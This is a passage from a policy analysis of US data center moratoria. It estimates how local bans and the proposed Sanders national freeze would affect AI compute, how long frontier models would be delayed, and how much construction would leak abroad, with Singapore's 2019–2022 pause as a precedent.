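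Temporary moratoria sometimes become permanent. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for one year and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, which would rule out any large AI site. AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*, a guide for local officials, lists Groton as a strong example and recommends pauses of at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. Developers could reasonably see Groton as evidence that a pause can lead to a ban.

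### Counts of moratoria and cancelled projects

At least 100 localities had approved moratoria by late July 2026, according to Brookings. Troutman Pepper Locke reported more than 100 in May, citing Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's press release announcing their bill. The number is plausible but a rough minimum, and the May figure comes from people campaigning for a moratorium. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so the vast majority have no moratorium, although many would never attract a large data center.

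Counts of the states that have considered a moratorium vary. Brookings found that at least 15 had considered a pause, but also cited the National Conference of State Legislatures for "more than half a dozen." Troutman Pepper Locke named ten states with bills, including some whose bills were no longer active. A state can be counted as "considering" a moratorium because of a governor's remark, a bill that never got a hearing or a bill that passed.

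There are two main estimates of how many projects local opposition affected in 2025:

| Estimate | Projects | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, an energy news site | over 25 | more than $50 billion | projects cancelled after local opposition |
| New York Times figures cited by Troutman Pepper Locke | 48 | at least $156 billion | projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition, if their value was public |

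The larger estimate includes delays, so some of those data centers may already be under construction. Neither estimate isolates the effect of moratoria, because residents can also stop a project through a zoning vote or a lawsuit, or by persuading the developer that it will lose. Understanding AI reported Heatmap's finding that 40 percent of projects facing local opposition were canceled, which suggests that opposition can stop many projects even without a moratorium.

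The cancelled projects were large for the towns involved but modest compared with the industry's spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers and the chips inside them. Heatmap's $50 billion figure for cancelled projects is about an eighth of that. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because developers would have spread their spending over several years, and some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers.

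It also leaves out anything that developers built elsewhere instead. The largest data centers have kept growing quickly throughout this period.

### Projects that moved to another place

Economists use the term "leakage" for construction that moves elsewhere because of a local restriction. Suppose a county moratorium blocks a 100-megawatt data center and the developer builds an 80-megawatt one in the next county instead. Leakage is then 80 percent, and the moratorium has reduced national construction by only 20 megawatts.

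Supporters of a national moratorium often point to an xAI project that moved from Memphis across the state line to Mississippi. The AI Now Institute cites a news report on the $20 billion data center that xAI planned to build there. That amount equals two-fifths of the total value of the projects on Heatmap's list of cancellations.

In the second example, a developer withdrew a proposed data center in Matthews, North Carolina, and then proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north in Stokes County, according to an Understanding AI article. A reader of the article doubted that the second project was a replacement for the first, writing that the Matthews site was 120 acres while the Stokes County plan covers 1,800 acres next to a coal power plant. If the reader is right, the developer might have wanted the larger site anyway, and the Matthews withdrawal could have prevented some construction.

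These cases show that developers can move, but not how often they do. From the accounts available, both moves appear to have followed local opposition rather than a moratorium. Measuring leakage would require knowing what each developer would have built if nobody had objected, which companies have little reason to disclose. Leakage is probably high for large AI sites, because demand for computing power is strong and a data center used to train models does not need to be near its users. It would be lower where good alternative sites are scarce, since the large power connections developers need can take years to get.

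The AI Now Institute describes the result as a collective action problem. A county that rejects a data center gives up the tax revenue and construction jobs, but its residents may still breathe the pollution or pay for grid upgrades if the developer builds in a neighboring county. So each county has a reason to accept the project, even if all the counties in the region would prefer that none did. The institute therefore recommends statewide moratoria as well as local ones, and a national moratorium to stop developers from going to whichever state has the weakest rules.

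This is a good argument for a national rule, but not necessarily for a freeze. National limits on turbine pollution would also have prevented xAI from finding weaker rules in Mississippi, while letting the company build if it met the limits. The case for a freeze is stronger for people who want to reduce total computing power. Local moratoria can do little for them, because they gain nothing when a data center moves from Tennessee to Mississippi. A national freeze would prevent companies from building in another state instead, though they might still build abroad.

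### The Brookings objection

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that moratoria are not a substitute for oversight. It accepts that a pause can give a community time to negotiate with a developer or decide whether it wants a data center. But it says moratoria "will not slow the national momentum" behind projects already under way or stop the growth in demand for computing power. It expects conflicts to continue unless officials use the time to gather data, make companies more open about their plans, and work with residents and the industry.

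Supporters can fairly reply that Brookings is mostly describing local and state moratoria, which leave developers free to build elsewhere and often spare projects in progress. The Sanders bill would stop construction nationwide, including on half-built sites, so developers could not avoid it by moving to another part of the country, as they can with a six-month pause in a Michigan township. The record of local moratoria is therefore weak evidence of how far a national freeze would slow construction.

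The second part is harder to answer. Supporters agree that a pause should produce rules. They might add that officials cannot write them well while developers are winning approvals every month, because the rules would come too late for the largest sites. That is a reasonable case for pausing first, but only if officials then use the pause to write the rules.

The Sanders bill would do fairly well at collecting data. Its quarterly reports on each site's energy, water, pollution and finances would supply much of the information that Brookings says researchers lack because companies keep it private. The bill would do less well at producing rules, because it leaves them to Congress. Hochul, by contrast, gave named agencies specific tasks, most of them with dates, and environmental groups could read a draft and object to it within four months.

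## Whether a freeze would limit the compute used to train frontier models

A strict freeze would eventually limit how much compute companies could use to train a frontier model, but perhaps not in its first year or two. Companies use most of their chips for other work and could move many of them to training. They could also run the chips for longer, link several data centers together, and look for algorithms that need less compute. How much a freeze would slow them down depends on how much each of these measures could help, and on whether the freeze covered half-built sites and new chips.

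### From buildings to models

The compute that goes into training a model is the product of five terms:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × share × duration

- chips: how many the company has, whether it owns or rents them
- peak speed: how many operations each chip could do per second if it never had to wait
- utilization: the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice
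- share: the fraction of the company's chips that work on this particular run
- duration: how long the run lasts, in seconds

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can do nearly a quadrillion operations per second. Assuming that 10 percent of OpenAI's chips worked on one training run for 100 days at 30 percent utilization, the run would have used about 450 septillion operations. That total is realistic, since Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, took about 500 septillion.

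A construction freeze would limit the number of chips a company can run, because existing buildings have a limited power supply. A ban on upgrades would also stop owners from swapping in faster chips. The company would still control other factors, including the share of its chips used for a training run and the length of the run. If it raised that share from 10 percent to 80 percent and the length from 100 days to 200, the run would use 16 times as much compute without any new chips.

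### Existing capacity and the construction pipeline

The United States probably has around 30 gigawatts of AI data centers, though this is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a world total of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, and companies have built a lot since. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites then in its database held 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The database now covers 99 sites with 20.4 gigawatts of capacity. If they hold a similar share, the world total is about 45 gigawatts. The estimate of 30 gigawatts for the United States assumes that it has two-thirds of that total; Ostrovsky writes only that it has a large share.

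American data centers of all kinds needed almost 50 gigawatts of power in 2025, according to Utility Dive. *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), from the research firm BloombergNEF, forecasts that they will have 118 gigawatts of capacity in 2030 and 194 in 2035, with AI taking more than half. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52 percent in about seven months, mainly because developers had announced another 101 gigawatts of projects.

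Hispa's *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (2026) counts 3,045 American projects that are not yet operating. Developers announced 819 projects from January through October 2026, more than the 764 in all of 2025. But many of these may never be built. Synergy Research Group counts only about 45 gigawatts in the known American pipeline (Fierce Network, *AI demand pushes US data center capacity toward a doubling by 2029*, 2026), less than half of what BloombergNEF added to its own pipeline count in those seven months. Companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest projects on BloombergNEF's list.

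The biggest campuses are more certain because construction has started. According to Epoch AI, the five with the largest planned capacity are Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, Meta's Hyperion, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Together they should have about 9.1 gigawatts of computing hardware when the last is finished in 2028. About 2.3 gigawatts of this is already in place at New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Colossus 2 reached 1,246 megawatts by late November and is now the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's database.

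The leading AI companies are counting on much more computing capacity. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It told investors that it had identified over 8 gigawatts and planned to have 30 by 2030, according to taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic has committed to spending $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Of this, $125 billion to $150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, much of which presumably does not exist yet. Anthropic told prospective investors that its frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute." This dependence is clearly a real risk, although companies also have legal reasons to list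 every risk in a prospectus.

### What three kinds of freeze would stop

A freeze could cover only new sites, or also construction already under way, or both of those and new chips in existing buildings. To compare these options, suppose that a freeze begins in January 2027, and that without it the capacity of American data centers of all kinds would grow in a straight line from 50 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 118 at the end of 2030. That is just under 14 gigawatts a year.

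A ban on new sites would have no effect for about two years. Construction takes 2.3 years from groundbreaking for the largest technology companies and 2.7 years for others, according to BloombergNEF, though some large AI campuses take less than two. Sites already under construction would therefore keep opening until about mid-2029. By the end of 2030, the ban would have stopped around 20 gigawatts of capacity. Its effect would be much greater by 2035, because nearly all of the 76 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects after 2030 would be at sites not yet started.

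If the freeze also stopped construction already under way, no new capacity would open once it began. Such a freeze would hold back about 54 gigawatts by the end of 2030, presumably more than half of it for AI. It might also leave companies with nowhere to install chips they had already bought. At the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, but only about 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

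A ban on both new sites and chip upgrades would stop the same 20 gigawatts as a ban on new sites alone, because companies could still finish the campuses they had started. But it would also limit the growth of computing power inside existing buildings. AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so an owner who replaced every chip after two years could get nearly twice as much computing from the same power supply.

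| Freeze from January 2027 | Capacity stopped by end of 2030 | When growth in megawatts stops | Newer chips in existing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sites only | about 20 GW | about mid-2029 | allowed |
| New sites and work under way | about 54 GW | at once | allowed |
| New sites and upgrades | about 20 GW | about mid-2029 | banned |
| Sanders bill (all of these) | about 54 GW | at once | banned |

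The U.S. Senate bill is the strictest of the four, but the capacity figure in its row is too high because the bill would probably still allow ordinary air-cooled data centers.

The effect of a freeze would depend about as much on its start date as on its wording. A freeze is very unlikely to become law before January 2029. By then, on the same linear projection, the United States would have about 91 gigawatts of data center capacity, and all five of the largest campuses should be finished, so companies would enter the freeze with far more compute than they have now.

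### Moving chips from other work to training

OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, more of its compute went to R&D. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its total expenses of about $9.7 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

Final training runs account for only a small part of spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with less than 10 percent of it going to final runs. They put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

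So a company could train much larger models with the chips it has. Suppose that its largest run uses 10 percent of its compute and could use 80 percent. It can then make the run eight times as large without a new chip. If frontier training runs grow fourfold each year, this is enough to stay on trend for

ln 8 / ln 4 = 1.5 years.

Fourfold growth is a slightly cautious assumption, since Epoch AI's central estimate is fivefold, with a plausible range of four to six. OpenAI's total computing power also grew at the fourfold rate in 2024 and 2025.

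The 10 percent is harder to pin down. Denain and Wu's figure is a share of R&D spending over a whole year. If R&D is half of all compute, final runs took about 5 percent of the company's total. But a run doesn't last all year. If OpenAI had done all of that training in one three-month run, the run would have occupied about 20 percent of its chips while it lasted. The answer changes a good deal with the starting share:

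| Share of compute in the largest run now | Room to grow, up to 80 percent | Years on trend at fourfold growth | Years on trend at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 16 times | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 percent | 8 times | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 percent | 4 times | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The 80 percent figure is probably too high, because the company would have to fit all of its research and customer use into the remaining fifth of its compute during the run. Revenue from customers pays for the chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A company that cut off most of its users for three months might have trouble winning them back or paying for its compute.

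Some chips are also hard to switch to other work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run partly on servers owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developers may not be able to reassign those servers to research. Anthropic's compute includes chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The company can run different jobs on different chips, but using all of them in one training run would be much harder. A run eight times as large as any before it also needs more advance testing, which takes compute. If a company could raise the share of its compute used for one training run from 10 percent to only 40 percent, it would stay on trend for one year instead of 1.5.

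The example also leaves out the company's option to rent more chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 percent. Other companies use the rest for things like recommending videos and running smaller models. Compute can change hands quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of a competitor's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A company that doubled its stock this way would stay on trend for another six months, but it would have to outbid the other users, and not every developer could do it at once.

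A company can expand its largest training run by moving chips from other work. Once the run uses all the chips the company can spare, it can't grow further unless the company gets more chips or uses them more efficiently.

### Linking sites, training for longer and installing newer chips

A training run that uses most of a company's chips has to use several data centers, because no company keeps all its chips in one place. In the simplest method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. This requires a lot of communication over long distances, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Researchers have developed methods that combine the copies less often.

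Training a frontier model across several sites looks feasible. Researchers at Epoch AI worked out how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. They expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, presumably because it is easier to keep a run in one place. A freeze would prevent developers from building those sites and give them a strong reason to link the ones they had. Google already has groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, and *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, describes training across campuses as a growing focus for the industry.

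According to Epoch AI, the largest training run in late 2027 could need the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s if late-2025 trends continue. No site in its database has that many. The two largest, Colossus 2 with about 1.48 million and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene with about 1.02 million, would together be just about enough if one company could use both. A freeze would therefore not prevent runs of that size as long as companies could connect their sites. Linking sites lets a company use a larger share of the computing power it already has, but doesn't add any.

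Companies could also train for longer, but the benefit would be limited. A 200-day run uses twice as much compute as a 100-day run, which equals six months of growth at the fourfold rate. But the model is finished 100 days later, so the company gains less than three months. The largest possible gain is about three months, from a run of about 260 days. During a longer run, the company may also be unable to adopt better methods developed after the run began.

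Companies could get a little more training compute from their chips by raising utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent in the main stage of training. A company that went from 25 to 35 percent would gain as much compute as about three months of growth at the trend rate. Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, so companies may have more room to improve there.

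If the freeze allowed upgrades, newer chips would provide a steadier source of growth, adding computing power at about 1.4-fold a year from the same power supply. Stargate Abilene already gets about 57 percent more computing power per megawatt than New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's older Trainium2 chips. If Amazon refitted New Carlisle to match Abilene's efficiency, it would gain the equivalent of over 460,000 H100s without using any more power. Upgrades could therefore make a long freeze much less restrictive, but they could not sustain the fourfold annual growth in training compute that companies are used to. An owner would have to replace every chip every year to get the full 1.4-fold increase, and some older buildings would need new cooling before they could hold the latest racks.

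### Better algorithms with the same chips

Of the ways around a freeze, better algorithms are the hardest to stop, because developing them doesn't require building permits. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a company with a fixed stock of chips could match this year's best model next year with about a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a considerably better one.

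But researchers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, tried to measure how much. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. All were used in, or inspired parts of, two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips the researchers had used.

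Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 40 quintillion operations on a single machine with eight GPUs. Training Grok 4 took over 12 million times as many. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many GPUs, required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

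Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have made about half of the innovations under a legal cap of eight H100s. The estimate was also about half for a cap set at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A construction freeze is far less restrictive than either cap. Barnett found that the number of operations used for innovations had grown about 2.5-fold a year and the amount of hardware about 2.1-fold. He projected that by 2028 the median innovation would require around 1,000 H100s and a septillion operations. At 30 percent utilization, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done a septillion operations in about half an hour. If the hardware requirement kept growing at the same rate after 2028, the median innovation would not need that many chips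 for almost ten more years.

A good counter-argument is that these figures understate how much compute researchers used, because, as Barnett acknowledges, the papers leave out failed experiments and early exploration. The papers also leave out much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model, along with anything that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. The study does not cover post-training, in which developers refine a pretrained model, for instance with reinforcement learning.

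In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute other than final training runs, which suggests that finding good ideas takes far more than a few GPUs. Some ideas look useless in small models but help large ones a great deal, or the reverse, so a lab with little compute may pursue the wrong ones. Companies also increasingly use AI agents to do research, and running those agents takes compute.

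Researchers would adapt to some extent. Epoch AI points out that developers with little compute find it harder to run experiments and train large models, but that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods that need less compute. DeepSeek's example is less encouraging for frontier companies, because a company that is behind can learn from what the leaders have already tried, while the leaders would have nobody to copy under a freeze.

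Companies could work around a freeze by moving chips from experiments to a giant training run or by finding better algorithms, but it seems unlikely that any company could get the full benefit of both. Chips used for the training run are not available for the experiments that improve algorithms. A company that gave 80 percent of its compute to one run might stay on trend in training compute for 1.5 years, but it would probably fall behind in algorithms during that time.

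### How long a freeze would delay frontier models

A rough estimate of the delay caused by a freeze combines growth in training compute with gains in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a company's effective compute grows 12-fold a year. It would grow more slowly under a freeze that stopped all construction and upgrades. The delay is how long the freeze has lasted minus how long the same progress would have taken without it.

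Two sets of assumptions give a reasonable range. In the case more favorable to companies, they make their largest training run eight times as large by moving chips from other uses, and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. In the less favorable case, they can only double the run because they need the other chips for customers and research, and algorithms improve half as fast, by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

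In the favorable case, effective compute grows 216-fold (8 × 3 × 3 × 3) during a three-year freeze. Without a freeze, companies would have achieved that growth in about 2.2 years, so the delay is about ten months. In the unfavorable case, effective compute grows only about tenfold, which would normally have taken 11 months, so the delay is about two years.

| Length of a strict freeze | Delay, favorable case for companies | Delay, unfavorable case |
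|---|---|---|
| 1 year | none | 6 months |
| 3 years | 10 months | 2 years 1 month |
| 5 years | 1 year 11 months | 3 years 7 months |

A ban on new sites alone would limit compute much less than a strict freeze, because for about two years companies could keep opening sites they had already started. A three-year ban of this kind would have roughly the same effect as a one-year strict freeze, delaying frontier models by zero to six months. Also banning upgrades would lengthen the delay slightly.

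The table may overstate the delay, because training compute might not have kept growing fourfold a year even without a freeze. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to use up much of the world's spare compute within a few years, after which they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. If training compute would otherwise have grown only 2.5-fold a year, a strict three-year freeze would delay frontier models by four to 22 months. Companies could also shorten the delay by renting chips from others or building data centers abroad, which the estimate does not account for.

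However, the favorable case assumes that a company can give most of its chips to one training run while its research continues at full speed, which is hard to believe. A delay of somewhat more than a year therefore seems the best guess for a strict three-year freeze, if companies could not build abroad. They might recover part of the delay quickly once the freeze ended, especially if they had stockpiled chips during it.

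## Whether data centers would be built abroad instead

If Congress froze construction without restricting chip exports, companies would probably replace much of the lost American capacity abroad, though little of it in the first two years. The export ban in the Sanders bill could prevent most of this replacement for several years, because nearly all leading AI chips depend on American technology. But the ban would also deny chips to allies, and it would become less effective as China made more of its own.

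### The leakage rate

For a national freeze, leakage means construction that moves to other countries:

leakage rate = extra foreign capacity caused by the freeze ÷ US capacity prevented

Suppose a freeze prevents 20 gigawatts of data centers in the United States, and companies respond by adding 8 gigawatts abroad. The leakage rate is then 40 percent, and the world has 12 gigawatts less than it would have had without the freeze.

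Leakage includes only foreign data center capacity that would not have been built without the moratorium. A campus in Abu Dhabi that would have opened anyway is not leakage. If an American AI company outbids a bank for space in a Malaysian data center that was already under construction, that is not leakage either, even though AI developers end up with more compute. The leakage rate can therefore understate how much frontier AI development moves abroad because of a moratorium.

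Construction moving abroad would not matter to people who only want to keep pollution out of their own neighborhood. It would matter to people worried about climate change or dangerous AI models, because carbon dioxide warms the climate equally whether it is emitted in Malaysia or Tennessee, and training a dangerous model in Abu Dhabi would not make it safer.

### Singapore's moratorium

The closest precedent is Singapore, a city-state that paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. It had become Southeast Asia's main hub for them, and growth was speeding up. The government had approved 768 megawatts of data centers on industrial state land in five years, up from 307 in the previous five, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's 2021 answer to parliament, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*. ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres* reports that data centers used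 about 7 percent of the country's electricity by 2020.

Singapore's government was worried about electricity, water and its climate commitments. In 2019 it told the industry that it would stop releasing state land for data centers and allow no new ones on state land it had already released. Projects with earlier approval went ahead, according to iTNews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*, and by 2021 the country had about 1,000 megawatts in operation.

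Developers turned to neighboring countries, especially to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor went from almost no capacity in 2020 to 397 megawatts in 2024, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, a regional economic research organization. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 megawatts, nearly as much as Singapore's 1,118 (Business Today's *Johor Propels Malaysia In Asia Pacific As The Region’s Largest Data Centre* (2026)). A Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026), puts the resulting investment in Johor at $35 billion and names Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba among the investors. Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, also grew quickly, according to the market research firm DC Byte (2024).

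Any leakage rate calculated from these numbers depends on how much of Johor's capacity is attributed to the moratorium and which year is used. If Singapore had kept approving 154 megawatts a year, its average over the previous five years, a three-year pause would have prevented about 460 megawatts. Leakage was then 86 percent if the moratorium caused everything in Johor by 2024, and 43 percent if it caused half. Using Johor's capacity in 2026 would give a rate of up to 240 percent. A rate above 100 percent is possible in principle, since developers who find cheap land may build more than they first planned.

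But much of Johor's growth probably had other causes. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and an executive at the data center company PDG told The Edge Singapore that both the surge in AI and the moratorium had driven its construction in Johor. AMRO also credits Malaysia's cheap electricity, plentiful water and neutrality between the United States and China. Land clearing at one of Johor's largest AI sites began only in June 2023, after the moratorium had ended. The site had 473 megawatts of computing hardware by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026).

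Singapore finished its review in January 2022 and began selectively approving new data centers again. It awarded 80 megawatts of capacity in 2023 (Caillavet, *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*, 2025). In August 2026 it provisionally awarded 50 megawatts each to four companies, chosen from more than 20 proposals. The companies must use liquid cooling and get at least half of their power from green sources (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre*, 2026). Officials had used the pause to consult the industry, and later developed a standard for running data centers at higher temperatures in the tropics (Singapore Ministry of Communications and Information, *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency*, 2024).

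Singapore adopted its rules, but the industry did not move back. Since reopening to new data centers, Singapore has awarded 280 megawatts, about a quarter of what Johor now has. AMRO expects Singapore's conditions to suit smaller operators better than hyperscalers, which will probably stay in Johor.

Singapore is a poor guide to the United States, mostly because of its size. The neighboring Malaysian state of Johor could absorb 460 megawatts. A strict American freeze starting in January 2027 would hold back about 54 gigawatts by the end of 2030, more than a hundred times as much. Developers have built, started or planned a total of 4.2 gigawatts in Johor (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*). Companies in Johor could also draw on Singapore's workers and undersea cables, and Singapore did not try to stop them from taking chips across the border.

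### How quickly companies could move

A new data center abroad would take at least two years. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, estimates the time from project approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Finding a site and getting early permits take additional time, as does reaching full capacity, which the report estimates at roughly a year for a 100-megawatt site.

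Companies would still have a strong reason to build abroad. The Carnegie estimates put the cost of a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt American data center at about $543 million, or more than 5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. An extra year's delay would move the United States from second to fifth of the ten countries studied, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada.

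Those estimates also suggest how long a company would wait for a freeze to end. If the war between the United States and Iran dragged on, a site in the UAE would be worth about 7.8 percent, or $780 million, less than an American one, while waiting 18 months would cost $877 million. A company that expected the freeze to last longer than about a year and a half would therefore do better to build in the Gulf, even during a long war. The estimates are rough and assume a fairly ordinary AI data center, but the freeze in the Sanders bill could easily last longer than 18 months.

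Electricity would limit a move abroad more than money would. The *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026), from the real estate consultancy Knight Frank, projects 33 gigawatts of new data centers worldwide over two years, 63 percent of it in North America. That leaves about 6 gigawatts a year for everywhere else. To replace all the American capacity that a strict freeze would prevent, the rest of the world would have to more than triple its rate of construction, and its power grids are not ready for that. Parts of the United Kingdom have waits of five years or more for a grid connection, and more than half of South Korea's power upgrade projects have run late.

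Without an export ban, chips would not be much of an obstacle to building abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. A moratorium would leave chip makers looking for other buyers, and companies with chips on order would need somewhere to install them. IT equipment accounts for about 80 percent of a data center's up-front cost and costs much the same everywhere, so a company could take most of its planned investment abroad.

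Distance would not be much of an obstacle either, and probably less of one than in Singapore, where many data centers served nearby customers. Sending a question across an ocean and back adds only one or two tenths of a second, which few chatbot users would notice. A company could also keep its most time-sensitive services in existing American data centers and move training abroad.

### Where they could build

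The Gulf states have money and energy, and they want the business. *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay in Asterisk by the technology policy advocate Nat Purser, cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. OpenAI's Stargate project includes a campus in the UAE. But an Iranian drone has hit an Amazon data center in the region, and Iran has threatened the Stargate site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million in war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million. Companies might also hesitate to keep their most valuable models where they have less protection against theft.

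Southeast Asia is less dangerous, and American companies are already there. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have invested $23.3 billion in Malaysia, according to Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*. AMRO projects that the country's data center capacity will grow from about 1 gigawatt at the end of 2025 to 3 or 4 by 2029. Developers have proposed almost 13 gigawatts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but Malaysia may not be able to power it all. By December 2024, data center applications for power equaled about 40 percent of the generating capacity of Peninsular Malaysia, where most of the population lives.

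Malaysians are also starting to object to data centers, for much the same reasons as Americans. Johor rejected around 30 percent of applications in mid-2024 and later banned the data centers that use the most water. In 2026, residents there held what Reuters called the country's first protests against a data center. A property consultant told Reuters that developers were showing more interest in Thailand.

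Europe has demand and capital but builds slowly. Its major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle. The European Union announced a program of AI "gigafactories" in early 2025 and had not started building any more than a year later. Finland has cheap power and a cool climate, which makes cooling easier. Canada also has both and borders the United States, so American companies might look there first.

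Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects planned outside the United States, Europe and China. Some of these will fail, but American companies could rescue or enlarge them faster than they could start new ones.

### What the export ban would cover

The export ban in the U.S. Senate bill would exempt only countries with laws comparable to those that would end the freeze. It has no exemption for American companies' own foreign sites, so a server that Microsoft shipped from Texas to its data center in Malaysia would count as an export like any other.

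The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia designs in California (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). A chip could go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

American law can still cover that shipment. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, the Commerce Department controls some chips made abroad with American software or technology, or in factories that depend on it. In January 2025, the department extended the rule for AI chips to the whole world. According to the Compute Law Blog, the worldwide scope has been in doubt since the government withdrew a related regulation, but the rule clearly still covers chips bound for China. The Sanders bill uses the definition of "reexport" in existing export law, so whether it covers chips made in Taiwan would probably depend on this rule. A law ordering a nearly worldwide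 ban would give the department good grounds to apply the rule everywhere.

The bill would do less to restrict chips already abroad. A company could keep running them, and could probably move them between its own sites in the same country, because export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in who uses an item or what it is used for. The bill also restricts shipments of hardware but not remote use, so OpenAI could rent an existing data center in Malaysia and use it from San Francisco. Since a freeze is very unlikely before 2029, companies would have more than two years to ship chips abroad before the ban began.

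Any country would find it hard to pass the test of "comparable" laws. Malaysia offers data center investors tax allowances of up to 100 percent, which conflicts with the condition on subsidies. The UAE does not allow independent trade unions. European countries with strong unions and strict AI laws would come closest, but the European Union plans to support its gigafactories with public money. The bill does not define "comparable," so a Commerce Department that opposed the ban could decide that many countries' laws qualified.

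In Asterisk, Purser calls the test a "strange form of American-centric, tech policy universalism" and argues that the United States should use its control over chips to win agreement on AI safety rather than on union labor or electricity bills. This seems right if the purpose is to prevent leakage. Finland's rules on construction apprenticeships have no bearing on whether a model trained there is dangerous. Other governments could realistically meet a narrower test, such as whether a country restricts frontier training.

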